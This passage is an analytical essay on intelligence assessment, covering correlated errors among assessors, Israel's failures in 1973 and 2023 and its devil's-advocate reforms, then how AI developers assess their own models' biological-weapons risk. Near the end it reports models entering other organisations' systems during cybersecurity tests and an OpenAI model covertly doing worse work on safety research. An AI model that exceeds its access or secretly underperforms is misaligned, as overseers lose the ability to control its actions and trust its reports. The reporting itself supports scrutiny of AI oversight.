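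Suppose, using invented numbers, that three assessors each miss 30% of coming attacks. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same attack 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time. Now suppose that 60% of the time all three repeat one shared judgement, which also misses 30% of attacks, and that they judge independently the rest of the time. All three then miss the same attack (0.6 × 0.3) + (0.4 × 0.027), or about 19%, of the time.

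Each assessor is as accurate as before, but the group is about seven times as likely to miss an attack. The table also shows the probability of war a leader should assign after all three say "no attack", if she started at 20% and the assessors never raise false alarms.

| How often all three repeat one judgement | Chance that all three miss an attack | Chance of war after all three predict none |
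|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 30% of the time | 11% | 2.7% |
| 60% of the time | 19% | 4.6% |
| Always | 30% | 7% |

If the three assessors share a judgement 60% of the time, a leader who treats them as independent will underestimate the chance of a miss by a factor of almost seven. Hiring a fourth assessor who shares the same judgement would cut that chance only from 19% to 18%, while halving the amount of sharing would cut it to 11%.

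Nobody can say what the true figure was in 1973. The agencies had different staffs and superiors, but they drew on much of the same intelligence, the same memory of 1967 and the same reassurance from Israel. The calculation also treats each agency as having a single opinion, even though Merrick, the NSA's analysts and the junior officers at the DIA disagreed with the official assessments. The United States therefore had more independent judgement than those assessments showed, but much of it was missing from the answers Kissinger could compare.

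The post-mortem's recommendations only partly addressed this. Most concerned communication, including one to replace the four situation reports that agencies issued separately in a crisis with a single report. That would have saved readers time, but it might also have hidden disagreements, as AMAN's single text did. The staff also wanted a systematic way to present the views of devil's advocates, which Shryock notes was their only proposal that dealt directly with preconceptions. Colby had already told Kissinger, in the CIA's *Critique of Middle East Crisis* (1973), that the agencies must build "an automatic challenge" to the consensus into their analysis. He also concluded that the United States had too little independent coverage of the region. Better coverage might have helped more than another analyst arguing from the same reports, because it would have given the agencies their own evidence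 for checking Israel's assurances.

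## Israel's intelligence reforms and the attack of 7 October 2023

Shlomo Gazit, who succeeded Zeira as Director in 1974, set up a department to argue against AMAN's own assessments, the kind of automatic challenge to the consensus that Colby wanted in Washington. The department outlasted several of the other reforms. In September 2023 the department's head warned that Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled the Gaza Strip, would soon start a fight with Israel. Hamas attacked on 7 October, fifty years and a day after the Yom Kippur War began, and killed more than 1,200 people.

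### What became of the recommendations

The Agranat Commission wanted ministers to hear from more than one assessor. According to *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007), the Mossad, the Foreign Ministry and the Shin Bet gained departments to analyse intelligence, and the army's regional commands began writing assessments to compete with AMAN's. Yosef Kuperwasser ran AMAN's Research Division, the successor to Shalev's department, until 2006.

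The Mossad's unit became established. The Knesset inquiry of 2004 found that research at the Mossad and the Shin Bet gave Israel a reasonable range of views in many fields. The Foreign Ministry's centre won praise for some years but then declined, and by 2004 it had so little money and so few staff that the inquiry called its contribution marginal, even negligible. The inquiry's members told the government either to fund the centre properly or to stop relying on it for national estimates.

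Roll links the centre's brief period of strength to Dayan, who became foreign minister in 1977. Dayan was less willing to share secrets with AMAN. Oren writes that Gazit knew nothing of Dayan's talks that year with Sadat's emissary in Morocco, so AMAN again had to judge Sadat's intentions without knowing what he was offering in private. This may help explain why AMAN suspected deception when Sadat flew to Israel.

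The least successful reform was the proposal for an intelligence adviser to the prime minister. Israel tried it several times, but Kuperwasser reports that no attempt lasted or had much effect. AMAN, the Mossad and the Shin Bet made clear that they would paralyse and isolate anyone who took the job. Harel's ten idle months as Eshkol's adviser had already shown that they could. Prime ministers did not want an adviser either, because they preferred to deal with the agency heads directly. For the same reason, the National Security Council that Israel founded in 1999 never gained oversight of intelligence.

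The commission had also told AMAN to pass on its researchers' disagreements. Gazit at first responded by committing himself to very little. Oren writes that in 1974, when it seemed Syria might attack again, Gazit gave Dayan "18 options". A list that long protects the assessor from blame but gives a minister little help in deciding what to do.

AMAN later let any analyst write a "different opinion" memo disputing his own department's conclusion. Kuperwasser says that senior officers do not hold these memos against analysts, but he concedes that analysts rarely write them. He suggests this may be because the official assessment already includes their views. Analysts may also doubt that dissent is as safe as senior officers think.

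### The devil's advocate department

AMAN's Review Department is better known by the Aramaic phrase *Ipcha Mistabra*, which means roughly that the opposite is more likely. Its officers read the analysts' papers and write papers arguing against them. They also write about sudden changes for the worse that nobody in the defence establishment expects. Kuperwasser describes the officers as experienced people whom the analysts respect. Their memos go directly to the Director's office and to all the major decision-makers.

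Since the mid-1980s the head of the department has reported directly to the Director, so the head of research cannot stop a memo that criticises his work. In 1973, Gedalia was able to stop Siman-Tov's papers.

The work is harder than it sounds. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, Kobi Michael's review of a 2023 history of the department, describes two of the difficulties:

- Analysts often state their conclusions too vaguely, or mix several together, so it is hard to find a claim to attack.
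- Officers whose job is to unsettle their colleagues wear out their welcome, and analysts stop including them in discussions.

The book recommends more dialogue with the analysts so that they do not take criticism personally. That would probably make the department more welcome, but might also make its papers less critical.

The department's influence has depended heavily on how much the Director trusts its head. Tamir Hayman, as Director, turned it into a civilian body. Attempts to create similar departments in the Mossad and the Shin Bet failed, as did a plan for a single one to serve all the agencies.

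There is little evidence of the department's effect. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's advocacy and cyber security* cites a case from the 2006 Lebanon war as one of the best-known examples of its impact. The department had argued that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, had Iranian anti-ship missiles. Naval intelligence denied it, so an Israeli ship sailed off Lebanon with its missile defences switched off, and a missile hit it and killed four people. The department was right, but nobody acted on its view in time, so the case is weak evidence of impact.

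The book argues that the department succeeds if it makes analysts compete over how to interpret the evidence and spell out their assumptions, so it would not judge the department by such cases. This fairly describes what criticism can do, but success by that standard is almost impossible to measure.

A former deputy foreign minister, writing in The Jerusalem Post in 2026, argues that the design is flawed because the head of the department serves under the Director whose organisation he criticises, and may depend on him for promotion. The department also stayed small while AMAN's collection units grew enormously. Its staff could not read the raw material, so they worked mostly from summaries that the analysts had already filtered. From the summaries alone, they could find a bad argument but were unlikely to discover an intercept that the analysts had left out.

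### Why AMAN stayed dominant

AMAN kept the largest body of analysts and led the yearly discussion of the national estimate with the government. To explain why reform stalled, Roll cites inertia, AMAN's own resistance, and Zvi Zamir's account of events in 1974. In Zamir's account, Peres, the new defence minister, and Allon, the new foreign minister, did not want the changes to give Prime Minister Rabin authority over intelligence, and Rabin did not think the matter was worth a quarrel.

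The Knesset inquiry listed committees and reports that had returned to the question in 1974, 1984, 1986, 1987 and the 1990s. Its members found that AMAN was still "the almost exclusive intelligence officer of the State". AMAN's Director had insisted to them, orally and in writing, that he was responsible for the overall national assessment. They replied that AMAN was claiming a role to which it was not entitled, and that no agency should be the "national evaluator". They wanted the Mossad to lead political and strategic research, and a civilian intelligence secretary to serve the prime minister.

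Former AMAN officers warned that such changes could do massive damage, and the government did not make them. A committee on security doctrine under Dan Meridor then recommended an intelligence staff alongside the prime minister and the cabinet. In 2007 the Winograd Commission, which reviewed the Lebanon war, advised that AMAN should deepen its strategic and political analysis for as long as it remained the national estimator in practice and nobody could replace it.

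Kuperwasser defends the arrangement. He argues that only AMAN can combine military, political and technical evidence into one picture, and that a country that depends on early warning to call up its army should keep its main assessor close to that army. He wrote in 2007 that the structure had no downside in practice, and that Israel had suffered no recent intelligence failure like the American ones over 11 September and Iraq. The first argument is persuasive. The second is hard to reconcile with the findings of the 2004 inquiry, to which he had testified. Its members called it a grave failure that Israel had not noticed Libya building up a nuclear programme.

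### Two agencies and Iraq's weapons

The same inquiry examined a case in which Israel had two assessors. Before the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003, both AMAN and the Mossad were nearly certain that Saddam Hussein had some remaining chemical and biological weapons and scores of missiles that could reach Israel, but the Americans found no such weapons. Before the invasion, the government had told the public to prepare sealed rooms, called up thousands of reservists and vaccinated some 17,000 medical and security workers against smallpox.

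The Mossad's agreement did not protect Israel from the mistake. The inquiry also warned of "reciprocal feedback", in which allied services treat each other's opinions as confirmation, much as AMAN and the CIA had done in October 1973. Oren notes that four American agencies made the same error about Iraq. He does not think multiple views solve the problem, and would prefer better people to another reorganisation.

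This error was one of excessive caution, so it did Israel far less harm than the error of 1973. But it showed that the Mossad could make the same mistake as AMAN even with its own research department.

### What Israel believed about Hamas

By 2023 AMAN believed that Israel's strength deterred Hamas and that Yahya Sinwar, its leader in Gaza, wanted quiet. According to Roll, Israel's political leaders shared this belief and did much to originate it. They thought that Hamas valued its rule over Gaza above everything else and would not risk a war. The belief also suited their strategy, because a hostile Hamas in Gaza, divided from the Palestinian Authority in the West Bank, gave them a reason not to negotiate over a Palestinian state.

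The Shin Bet shared responsibility with AMAN for analysing Gaza, though not necessarily on equal terms, and it did not offer ministers a different assessment of Hamas. Michigan Public (2025), reporting on the Shin Bet's own inquiry, says Israel had few spies in Gaza after Hamas uncovered a botched operation there in 2018. Israel also overestimated the strength of its border barrier.

Hamas's behaviour seemed to confirm the belief that it was deterred. Wagner (2024), in *Israel’s Intelligence Failure Prior to 7 October 2023*, points to its timid responses when Israel fought Islamic Jihad, a smaller Gaza group, in the two years before the attack. According to a Ynetnews review of the warnings, Hamas had also planned to invade during the autumn holidays of 2022 and again at Passover in 2023, but both times it postponed the attack to finish training its elite force. Israelis could take the resulting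 calm as proof of deterrence, as AMAN had done in May 1973.

Stein (2024) argues that explanations of surprise concentrate on psychology and organisational faults, but should also consider leaders' worldviews and the priorities that follow from them. Before the attack, Israel gave Gaza lower priority than other fronts. For years it had spent more on watching Lebanon and Iran. In May 2023, Roll reports, the intelligence officer of the army's Southern Command warned that Unit 8200, AMAN's signals unit, was collecting too little on Gaza, but nobody closed the gap. Weeks before the attack, the army moved three battalions from the Gaza border to the West Bank.

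### The warnings that existed

In the spring of 2022 the army obtained a Hamas plan, which the army called "Jericho Wall". According to Ynetnews, the plan described the later attack with considerable accuracy. That July Yaron Finkelman, then head of the army's Operations Division, led a meeting that resulted in orders to prepare for a war based on the plan, but the army did not carry them out. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff before the attack, learned of the plan only two weeks after the war began. Wagner reports that the army's Gaza Division thought the plan was an aspiration beyond Hamas's abilities.

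The best evidence that Hamas was becoming able to carry out the attack came from junior staff. Women soldiers who watched the border through cameras reported drills with drones and paragliders, and practice attacks on tanks. They later said senior officers had discounted them out of sexism and contempt for their low rank. Dawn's *Israeli intel warned of Hamas plans before October 7 attack* reports that in September 2023 Unit 8200 wrote a brief on elite Hamas fighters who were training to raid Israeli communities and take hostages.

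A sergeant in the unit, known only as V., saw that the drills matched Jericho Wall. In an email that IDA dates to late September or early October, she told the Gaza Division's intelligence officer and others that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel answered her warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me". The heads of AMAN, its Research Division and Unit 8200 say her document never reached them, according to Ynetnews.

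Unit 8200's own review gives a mundane reason why such material did not circulate. According to Wagner, who cites a journalist who read the review, the unit had begun to pool its intelligence in a searchable system and had stopped sending its assessments to senior officers. Analysts now had to know what to look for, and anyone who was sure that Hamas wanted quiet had little reason to search for signs of an invasion.

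The leaders did receive other warnings. Between March and July 2023 AMAN sent Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu four documents about how Israel's enemies saw the country's bitter dispute over its courts. The Times of Israel's *Weeks before Oct. 7, IDF chief warned Netanyahu* describes a similar letter from Halevi. On 24 July Ronen Bar, the head of the Shin Bet, told Netanyahu he was giving him "a warning of war", though he could not name a day. NIPP (2024) counts two written strategic warnings from AMAN and two from the Shin Bet, and says another was due on 8 October.

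These warnings were that Israel looked weak and that war had become more likely, and AMAN's analysis focused on Iran and Hezbollah. They did not contradict the belief about Hamas, because a reader could accept them and still think that Gaza was the quietest front.

Two foreign warnings remain in dispute. The newspaper *Haaretz* reported that the president of the United Arab Emirates told Netanyahu about a week and a half before the attack that Sinwar was planning a major operation. Egyptian sources say their intelligence chief also warned Netanyahu's office. The office denies both. Bar and Halevi say nobody told them of any Emirati warning. If the reports are true, the handling of these warnings resembles that of King Hussein's warning in 1973, which Meir shared with only a few people.

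### What the devil's advocate wrote

The head of the Review Department directly disputed the belief about Hamas. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* quotes a letter he wrote that December. He recalled arguing that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because events were turning against it, with Israel and Saudi Arabia moving towards normal relations and the Palestinian Authority showing signs of recovery.

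He put this in writing on 21 and 26 September and says both papers went to all the decision-makers in the army and the government. He repeated it at AMAN's annual strategic assessment on 26 September and at a weekly debate before the Director the next day.

No minister in 1973 received a paper from inside AMAN that disputed the estimate, whereas in 2023, by this account, ministers received two within a week. The leaders kept their view even though part of the reform had worked as its designers intended.

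The papers had weaknesses. The officer predicted a confrontation, which could have meant another exchange of rockets, and by his own summary his case rested on regional politics. V. and the border observers had evidence of what Hamas was training to do. Combining their evidence with his argument would have made a much stronger warning, but a small department that worked mainly from summaries would have had difficulty doing this.

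A professional dissenter also struggles to be believed when he means it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that leaders put the chance of an attack at 5%, and that the department objects to reassuring estimates in half of all quiet periods and before 90% of attacks. An objection should then raise their estimate only to about 9%. Now suppose that a veteran analyst warns of an attack in 2% of quiet periods and before 40% of attacks. Her warning should raise their estimate from 5% to about 51%, even though she misses more attacks than the department.

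Nobody knows the real figures, and the readers of the September papers may have ignored them for other reasons. But ministers can easily discount the department's objections because it has a duty to disagree, even though that duty makes it useful to analysts. It would help if the department's head marked the few cases in which he believed his own argument.

### The last night and the inquiries of 2025

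On the night before the attack, AMAN and Southern Command received at least five warning signs, including dozens of Israeli SIM cards being switched on in Gaza and unusual movements of Hamas's rockets. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that officers found a plausible explanation for each, mainly that similar things had happened before. Wagner writes that the army and the Shin Bet sent a few specialist counter-terrorist units south but did not alert the troops on the border.

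In July 2022 Finkelman concluded that Hamas could surprise Israel in only two ways. It could disguise the attack as an exercise, or Israel could wrongly assume that Hamas was on alert because it feared an Israeli strike. At three in the morning on 7 October 2023, by then in charge of Southern Command, he raised the possibility that Hamas was holding an exercise or feared an Israeli strike. AMAN had given the same two explanations for the Egyptian army's activity in October 1973.

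The Times of Israel's *Netanyahu’s office admits staff didn’t pass on alert* reports that the prime minister's staff had an alert hours before the attack and did not pass it to him.

The army published parts of its inquiry in February 2025. It found that AMAN's belief in deterrence had kept officers from reading the signs correctly, and that they had not used contrary evidence to test their assumptions. In March the Shin Bet admitted that it had largely failed to read the signals and had collected too little intelligence in Gaza. It also said it had recommended acting against Hamas, which suggests that it disagreed with the government to some extent over policy even though it misjudged what Hamas intended.

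Both bodies investigated themselves, and former senior officers who reviewed the army's inquiries found many of them incomplete. The Yeshiva World's *Israeli Intelligence Flagged* reports that the first investigations had left out the Jericho Wall warnings, which went back to 2018. The chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, then appointed outside experts to examine them.

### Whether Israel ever tried pluralism

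Roll judges that the 2023 failure was in some respects deeper than the one in 1973. The table lists the main differences, with details from Wagner and The Times of Israel.

| | October 1973 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who assessed the enemy | AMAN alone | AMAN and the Shin Bet |
| Where the mistaken belief came from | AMAN, on the basis of good Egyptian sources | Intelligence agencies and political leaders together |
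| Best human source | Marwan, whose last warning moved the cabinet | A new Shin Bet source, whose reported warning the service set aside |
| Dissenting papers that reached ministers | None | Two, from the devil's advocate |
| Senior figure with a rival view | Zvi Zamir, in Roll's account | None |

The last row makes 1973 look better than it was, because Zamir had shared much of the common view until the night before the war. Roll's point about 2023 is more accurate. The head of the Review Department disagreed, but he did not run an agency and had no sources of his own. Neither Bar nor anyone of his rank spent months telling ministers that Hamas was preparing to invade.

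Israel arguably never really tried pluralism. It let the Foreign Ministry's centre decay, gave the prime minister no lasting adviser, and kept the devil's advocate inside AMAN. Wagner adds that Israel has no body like Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee or the American National Intelligence Council, where professional staff weigh the evidence from every agency. If so, the attack is weak evidence of whether the commission's reforms would have worked.

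The other reading is that a second assessor does not help when everyone holds the same belief. Gaza is a good test of this because Israel came closer to pluralism there than it had on Egypt. The Shin Bet had its own agents and analysts, and its head answered to the prime minister rather than the army, but it still misread Hamas. The Iraqi case also supports this reading.

The second reading explains October 2023 better, but it does not refute the first. The two agencies were less independent than their separate chains of command suggest. Both lacked spies in Gaza and trusted the barrier, and both served leaders whose strategy assumed that Hamas was deterred. Assessors who share so much are likely to miss the same attack, as the American agencies did in 1973. Strengthening the Foreign Ministry's centre would have added another opinion, but probably no new evidence from inside Gaza.

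In 2023 Israel had dissenters but no way to make the people in charge of the estimate answer them. Wagner suggests requiring any assessment that discounts a warning to state which explanations the analysts had ruled out and what would follow if they were wrong. This would not have required a new agency. Someone would have had to explain in writing why a drill that matched Jericho Wall was only a drill, and a minister or a general could then have judged the explanation.

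Even that might not have been enough, given how much the government's policy depended on the belief. An estimate that Hamas was preparing for war would have implied that Netanyahu's approach to Gaza had failed.

### Inquiries and reforms in 2026

Three years after the attack, Israel still had no official inquiry with the standing of the Agranat Commission. *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7* (Yonatan, 2026) traces the delay to a dispute over who should appoint the members. Netanyahu wanted the coalition and the opposition to share the choice. Under a bill described in The Jerusalem Post's *Gov’t to High Court*, the Knesset would first try to appoint six members with the support of 80 of its 120 legislators, but the panel could work with as few as three.

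According to Ettinger's *Nearly three years after October 7, inquiry delayed* (2026), the coalition passed the bill's first reading in July so that the next Knesset could revive it. In August the attorney-general proposed leaving the decision to the next government (The Jerusalem Post, *Attorney-general proposes postponing October 7 inquiry until new gov't formed*). After the election Gadi Eisenkot, who had promised a state commission, was asked to form a government. In November, while Netanyahu was still caretaker prime minister, the new Knesset took a first step towards creating one (Al-Monitor, *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu*, 2026).

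In *Military Intelligence moves to the battlefield*, Ben Kimon (2026) describes how AMAN is already moving intelligence work closer to the fighting units and trying to overcome the arrogance that contributed to the failure. The Director has also strengthened the Review Department. But dozens of AMAN reservists, some of them lieutenant colonels, have told the State Comptroller that the organisation still silences dissent, according to Ynetnews' *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability*.

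A larger change would make the army less dependent on intelligence estimates. In October 2026, the army said it would base its readiness on what enemies can do rather than on what analysts think they intend, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to strengthen reserves, border communities after Oct. 7 review, chief says*. Yehoshua (2026) writes in *This is the most important lesson the IDF learned from October 7* that the army now wants to be able to fight through a surprise attack as well as prevent one.

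This is sensible for a short border like Gaza's, where a few more battalions might have saved many lives at modest cost. It is harder to do against every neighbour at once, because Israel still relies on reservists who have civilian jobs. Israel will have to decide which capabilities to guard against first, and that depends partly on what it thinks its neighbours intend. Roll also thinks it is too early to give up on strategic intelligence.

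In The Jerusalem Post, the former deputy foreign minister proposes a national oversight body outside the defence establishment. It would have a legal right to see every agency's raw material, and it would report to the prime minister, the defence minister, the security cabinet and a Knesset committee. Its staff would include academics, psychologists and technologists who had not made their careers in the army. Unlike the Review Department, it would not depend on the Director or on other people's summaries. It might also bring in people who do not share the agencies' assumptions, as long as the government did not fill it with retired intelligence officers.

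In *50 years and one day*, Milshtein (2026), a former intelligence officer, finds that Israel studied the surprise of 1973 for decades and still repeated the same groupthink and contempt for the enemy, which is a reason for caution about any such scheme. Roll does not call for replacing AMAN, but he wants the eventual commission to reconsider who should be Israel's national estimator, a question the Agranat Commission answered less than six months after the 1973 war began.

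## How AI developers assess the risks of their own models

The companies that build the most capable AI models also write the main assessments of how dangerous those models are. Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google all test their models before release, judge the results against rules they wrote themselves, and publish a report. Outsiders check some of this work, but what they can check depends largely on what the developer shows them.

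*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces rules on risk assessment to the 2024 Seoul AI Safety Summit, where 16 developers signed safety commitments. Laws in the European Union and California also call for risk assessments, but largely leave developers to choose the methods. The EU's code of practice asks for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and experts do not yet agree on which methods qualify.

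### From safety framework to release

A developer first writes a safety framework, which sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Each danger has a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives two for chemical and biological weapons:

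- A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons capable of catastrophic damage and to use them.
- A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whose skills are the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. A well-funded team would then no longer need to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

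Anthropic's definitions are public, but the company can change them. *Section 2*, an online summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, reports that the February 2026 version of the policy put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall judgements of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the latest changes.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that in established risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before it judges the risk. Anthropic may have had good reasons to revise its criteria, because the models and the knowledge about them change quickly. But only its staff know which results from the next model they had already seen when they chose the new wording.

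The developer then chooses the tests and runs them. Training produces a series of versions of a model, called snapshots. Developers also make a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, because a refusal can hide what a model can do. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house but gave outside testers access to some versions. Only the company has the full series of snapshots and knows how hard its staff worked to get the best performance out of them.

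The developer's staff must then decide what the scores mean. An engineer can estimate the risk of a reactor accident by breaking it into smaller failures, giving each a probability and combining them, as an American study of reactor safety did in 1975. Jackson and colleagues explain that this method suits AI models poorly because nobody can list in advance all the ways a general-purpose system might fail. The staff therefore have to rely on judgement. Outsiders read their conclusion but usually do not learn who disagreed with it or how sure each person was.

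The developer publishes its conclusions in a system card when it releases the model. Anthropic also issues periodic risk reports that cover all its models together. Companies differ widely in how much they publish. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz contrasts Google's brief overview of its tests of Gemini 3 Pro with the 150 pages that Anthropic published on Opus 4.5. He complains that both companies mention informative tests without giving the results. OpenAI ran its full set of pre-release safety tests on GPT-5.5 and collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, but in *GPT 5.5* Mowshowitz calls the system card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's.

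Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model and with which safeguards. Anthropic offers its most capable model in two forms. Claude Fable, which anyone can use, has filters that block dangerous requests about biology and hacking. Claude Mythos has looser filters and is available only to vetted users.

The company can adjust the filters later. In August it cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85% because the filters had been stopping too much harmless work, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Outsiders can see some of the effects of such changes by testing a model repeatedly. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a project to do this, started because system cards show how safeguards performed at launch but not afterwards.

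### The evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1

In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but judged that it fell short of CB-2. The company called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards in place. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September.

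The system card for Mythos 5.1 sets out the evidence at length, including five automated biology tests. For each test, Anthropic had chosen a score above which it would call the result notable.

| Test | Result for Mythos 5.1 | Mark for a notable result |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology planning tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | Above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | The experts' average, 0.221 |
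| Evading the checks of companies that make DNA to order | Met every criterion for 1 of 10 pathogens | All 10 pathogens |
| Modelling and designing RNA sequences | Above the 75th percentile of human participants | The 75th percentile |
| Predicting whether altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble | Better than a specialised protein model | The same protein model |

Mythos 5.1 passed the threshold in four of the five tests. In the RNA test, Anthropic compared it with 57 people from the top of the field's US job market, and one of the model's eight attempts at the prediction part beat the best human result. Anthropic regards tests like these as necessary but not sufficient, because they are short and tidy compared with real research. It also doubts that the DNA test shows whether the designs would work, and plans to drop it.

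Experts also tried to plan attacks with the model's help, which developers call red teaming. They rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given one of Anthropic's models a 4.

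A planning exercise with an outside group, Frontier Design, produced the result that is hardest to reconcile with the verdict. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in AI models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included plant disease specialists. Those teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which teams had specialists, and the best team without one beat a specialist team on every measure.

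Anthropic accepted Frontier Design's interpretation that the generalists had largely made up for their lack of expertise. CB-2 concerns whether a model can replace scarce expertise, and this interpretation implies that the model came close to doing so, though only for one problem and with only five teams.

Anthropic ruled out CB-2 because of four weaknesses that it considered disqualifying:

- The model rarely produced original ideas, and tended to return to the same design however people phrased the request.
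- It built on whatever plan the user proposed, and played down obstacles until someone challenged it.
- It sometimes misrepresented the findings of published research.
- It gave guesses as firm figures, and planned experiments that ignored limits such as the available staff.

This argument is reasonable, because if only an expert can catch the model's mistakes, a team without one will follow some bad plans, and the model has not replaced the expert. But *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the published evidence, points out that the verdict depends mostly on this human red teaming. The automated tests, which are easier to repeat, mostly supported the opposite conclusion.

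Anthropic also acknowledges that participants in the red teaming generally used a helpful-only version of the model, and it suspects that the weaknesses are somewhat worse in that version. The exercise may therefore have made the model look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic found similar weaknesses in the final version, and concludes that this problem lowers its confidence only modestly.

Anthropic gave the model wider biological safeguards than it had used for Opus 5, even without a finding of CB-2, so a wrong verdict would have done less harm. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that many real decisions now fall into this area between the thresholds, and proposes intermediate warning levels so that developers would have rules for such cases as well as for the extremes.

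### Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5.5 mainly by comparing it with the previous model, Mythos 5.1. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, again treats the model as having reached CB-1. It rules out CB-2 because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in the tests and had not improved on several of the disqualifying weaknesses. Opus 5.5 received the same wider safeguards.

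In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Of 32 participants in two research scenarios, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no plan so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overrated how new its ideas were.

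Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict. He describes the method as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes", though he thinks this leads to good decisions most of the time. He complains that Anthropic has not made clear what higher number would have crossed the threshold. The graders' estimate of working days rose by almost 80% between September and November, and readers cannot tell whether another rise of that size would change the verdict.

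Comparing each model with the last one also makes it easy to miss when small improvements add up to cross a threshold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model with a score of 100 could replace the scarce experts, and that the first model scores 80. If each later model scores 5% higher than the one before, the scores will be about 84, 88, 93, 97 and 102. Each release would look like a modest improvement, but the fifth of these later models would cross the threshold. Developers would catch this if they compared each model with a fixed threshold chosen in advance.

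Mowshowitz is more worried about a sudden change. He expects someone will eventually overcome the weaknesses that hold these models back, and he is not convinced that Anthropic's method will catch this in advance. He thinks there is only a small chance Mythos 5.2 has already passed the threshold.

Anthropic's own evidence gives his worry some support. Better prompts and better software around Mythos 5.1 partly corrected its weaknesses, although it still lacked original ideas. If someone found a much better technique after a release, a model that had passed its tests could become more dangerous without itself changing. An outside assessor who used the same techniques as the developer would also miss this risk.

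### Eleven months without filters

The assessments so far concern what a model can do, but the risk also depends on whether the safeguards are working, which is even harder to see from outside. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had been off for part of its traffic for eleven months.

According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so nobody could find suspicious requests later without going back to the raw transcripts.

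Anthropic then used another Claude model to search what people had written during those months. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red teaming. If the search was reliable, this suggests misuse was rare. But Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its contractors.

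Anthropic had published an earlier assessment of its own safety in February, while the filters were off on those platforms. Readers of that assessment could not have known the filters were off, just as Israel's ministers in 1973 could not see for themselves that the listening devices were off.

### Whether developers publish bad news

Anthropic disclosed the lapse about four months after it ended. In the same report, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found these cases in a review prompted by a similar disclosure from OpenAI. In November, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance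 on safety research tasks* that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without making this clear.

These findings were embarrassing, and some might never have come out if the companies had kept quiet. Their disclosure is good evidence that commercial interest does not always determine what a developer publishes.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Robinson's criticism deserves weight because he was well placed to know how OpenAI produced its reports, but it concerned the company's culture in general and does not show that any particular report was wrong.

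Outsiders also struggle to judge a company's candour from what it publishes. Suppose two developers have each published four damaging findings, but the first made five in total and the second made 20. The first has published 80% of its damaging findings and the second 20%, but an outsider who sees only the published findings cannot tell which company is more candid.

A dispute about another of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, illustrates the difficulty. In September Anthropic wrote that it had seen no sustained doubling of its pace of progress because of AI, but it had redacted many of the relevant measures from its public risk report. Mowshowitz thinks Mythos 5.2 should have triggered the threshold. He cites an estimate by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9,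 and possibly as much as 3. Because the estimate is so close to 2, the true figure could be above or below the threshold, and the public cannot see the evidence that would help settle the question.

### The case for self-assessment

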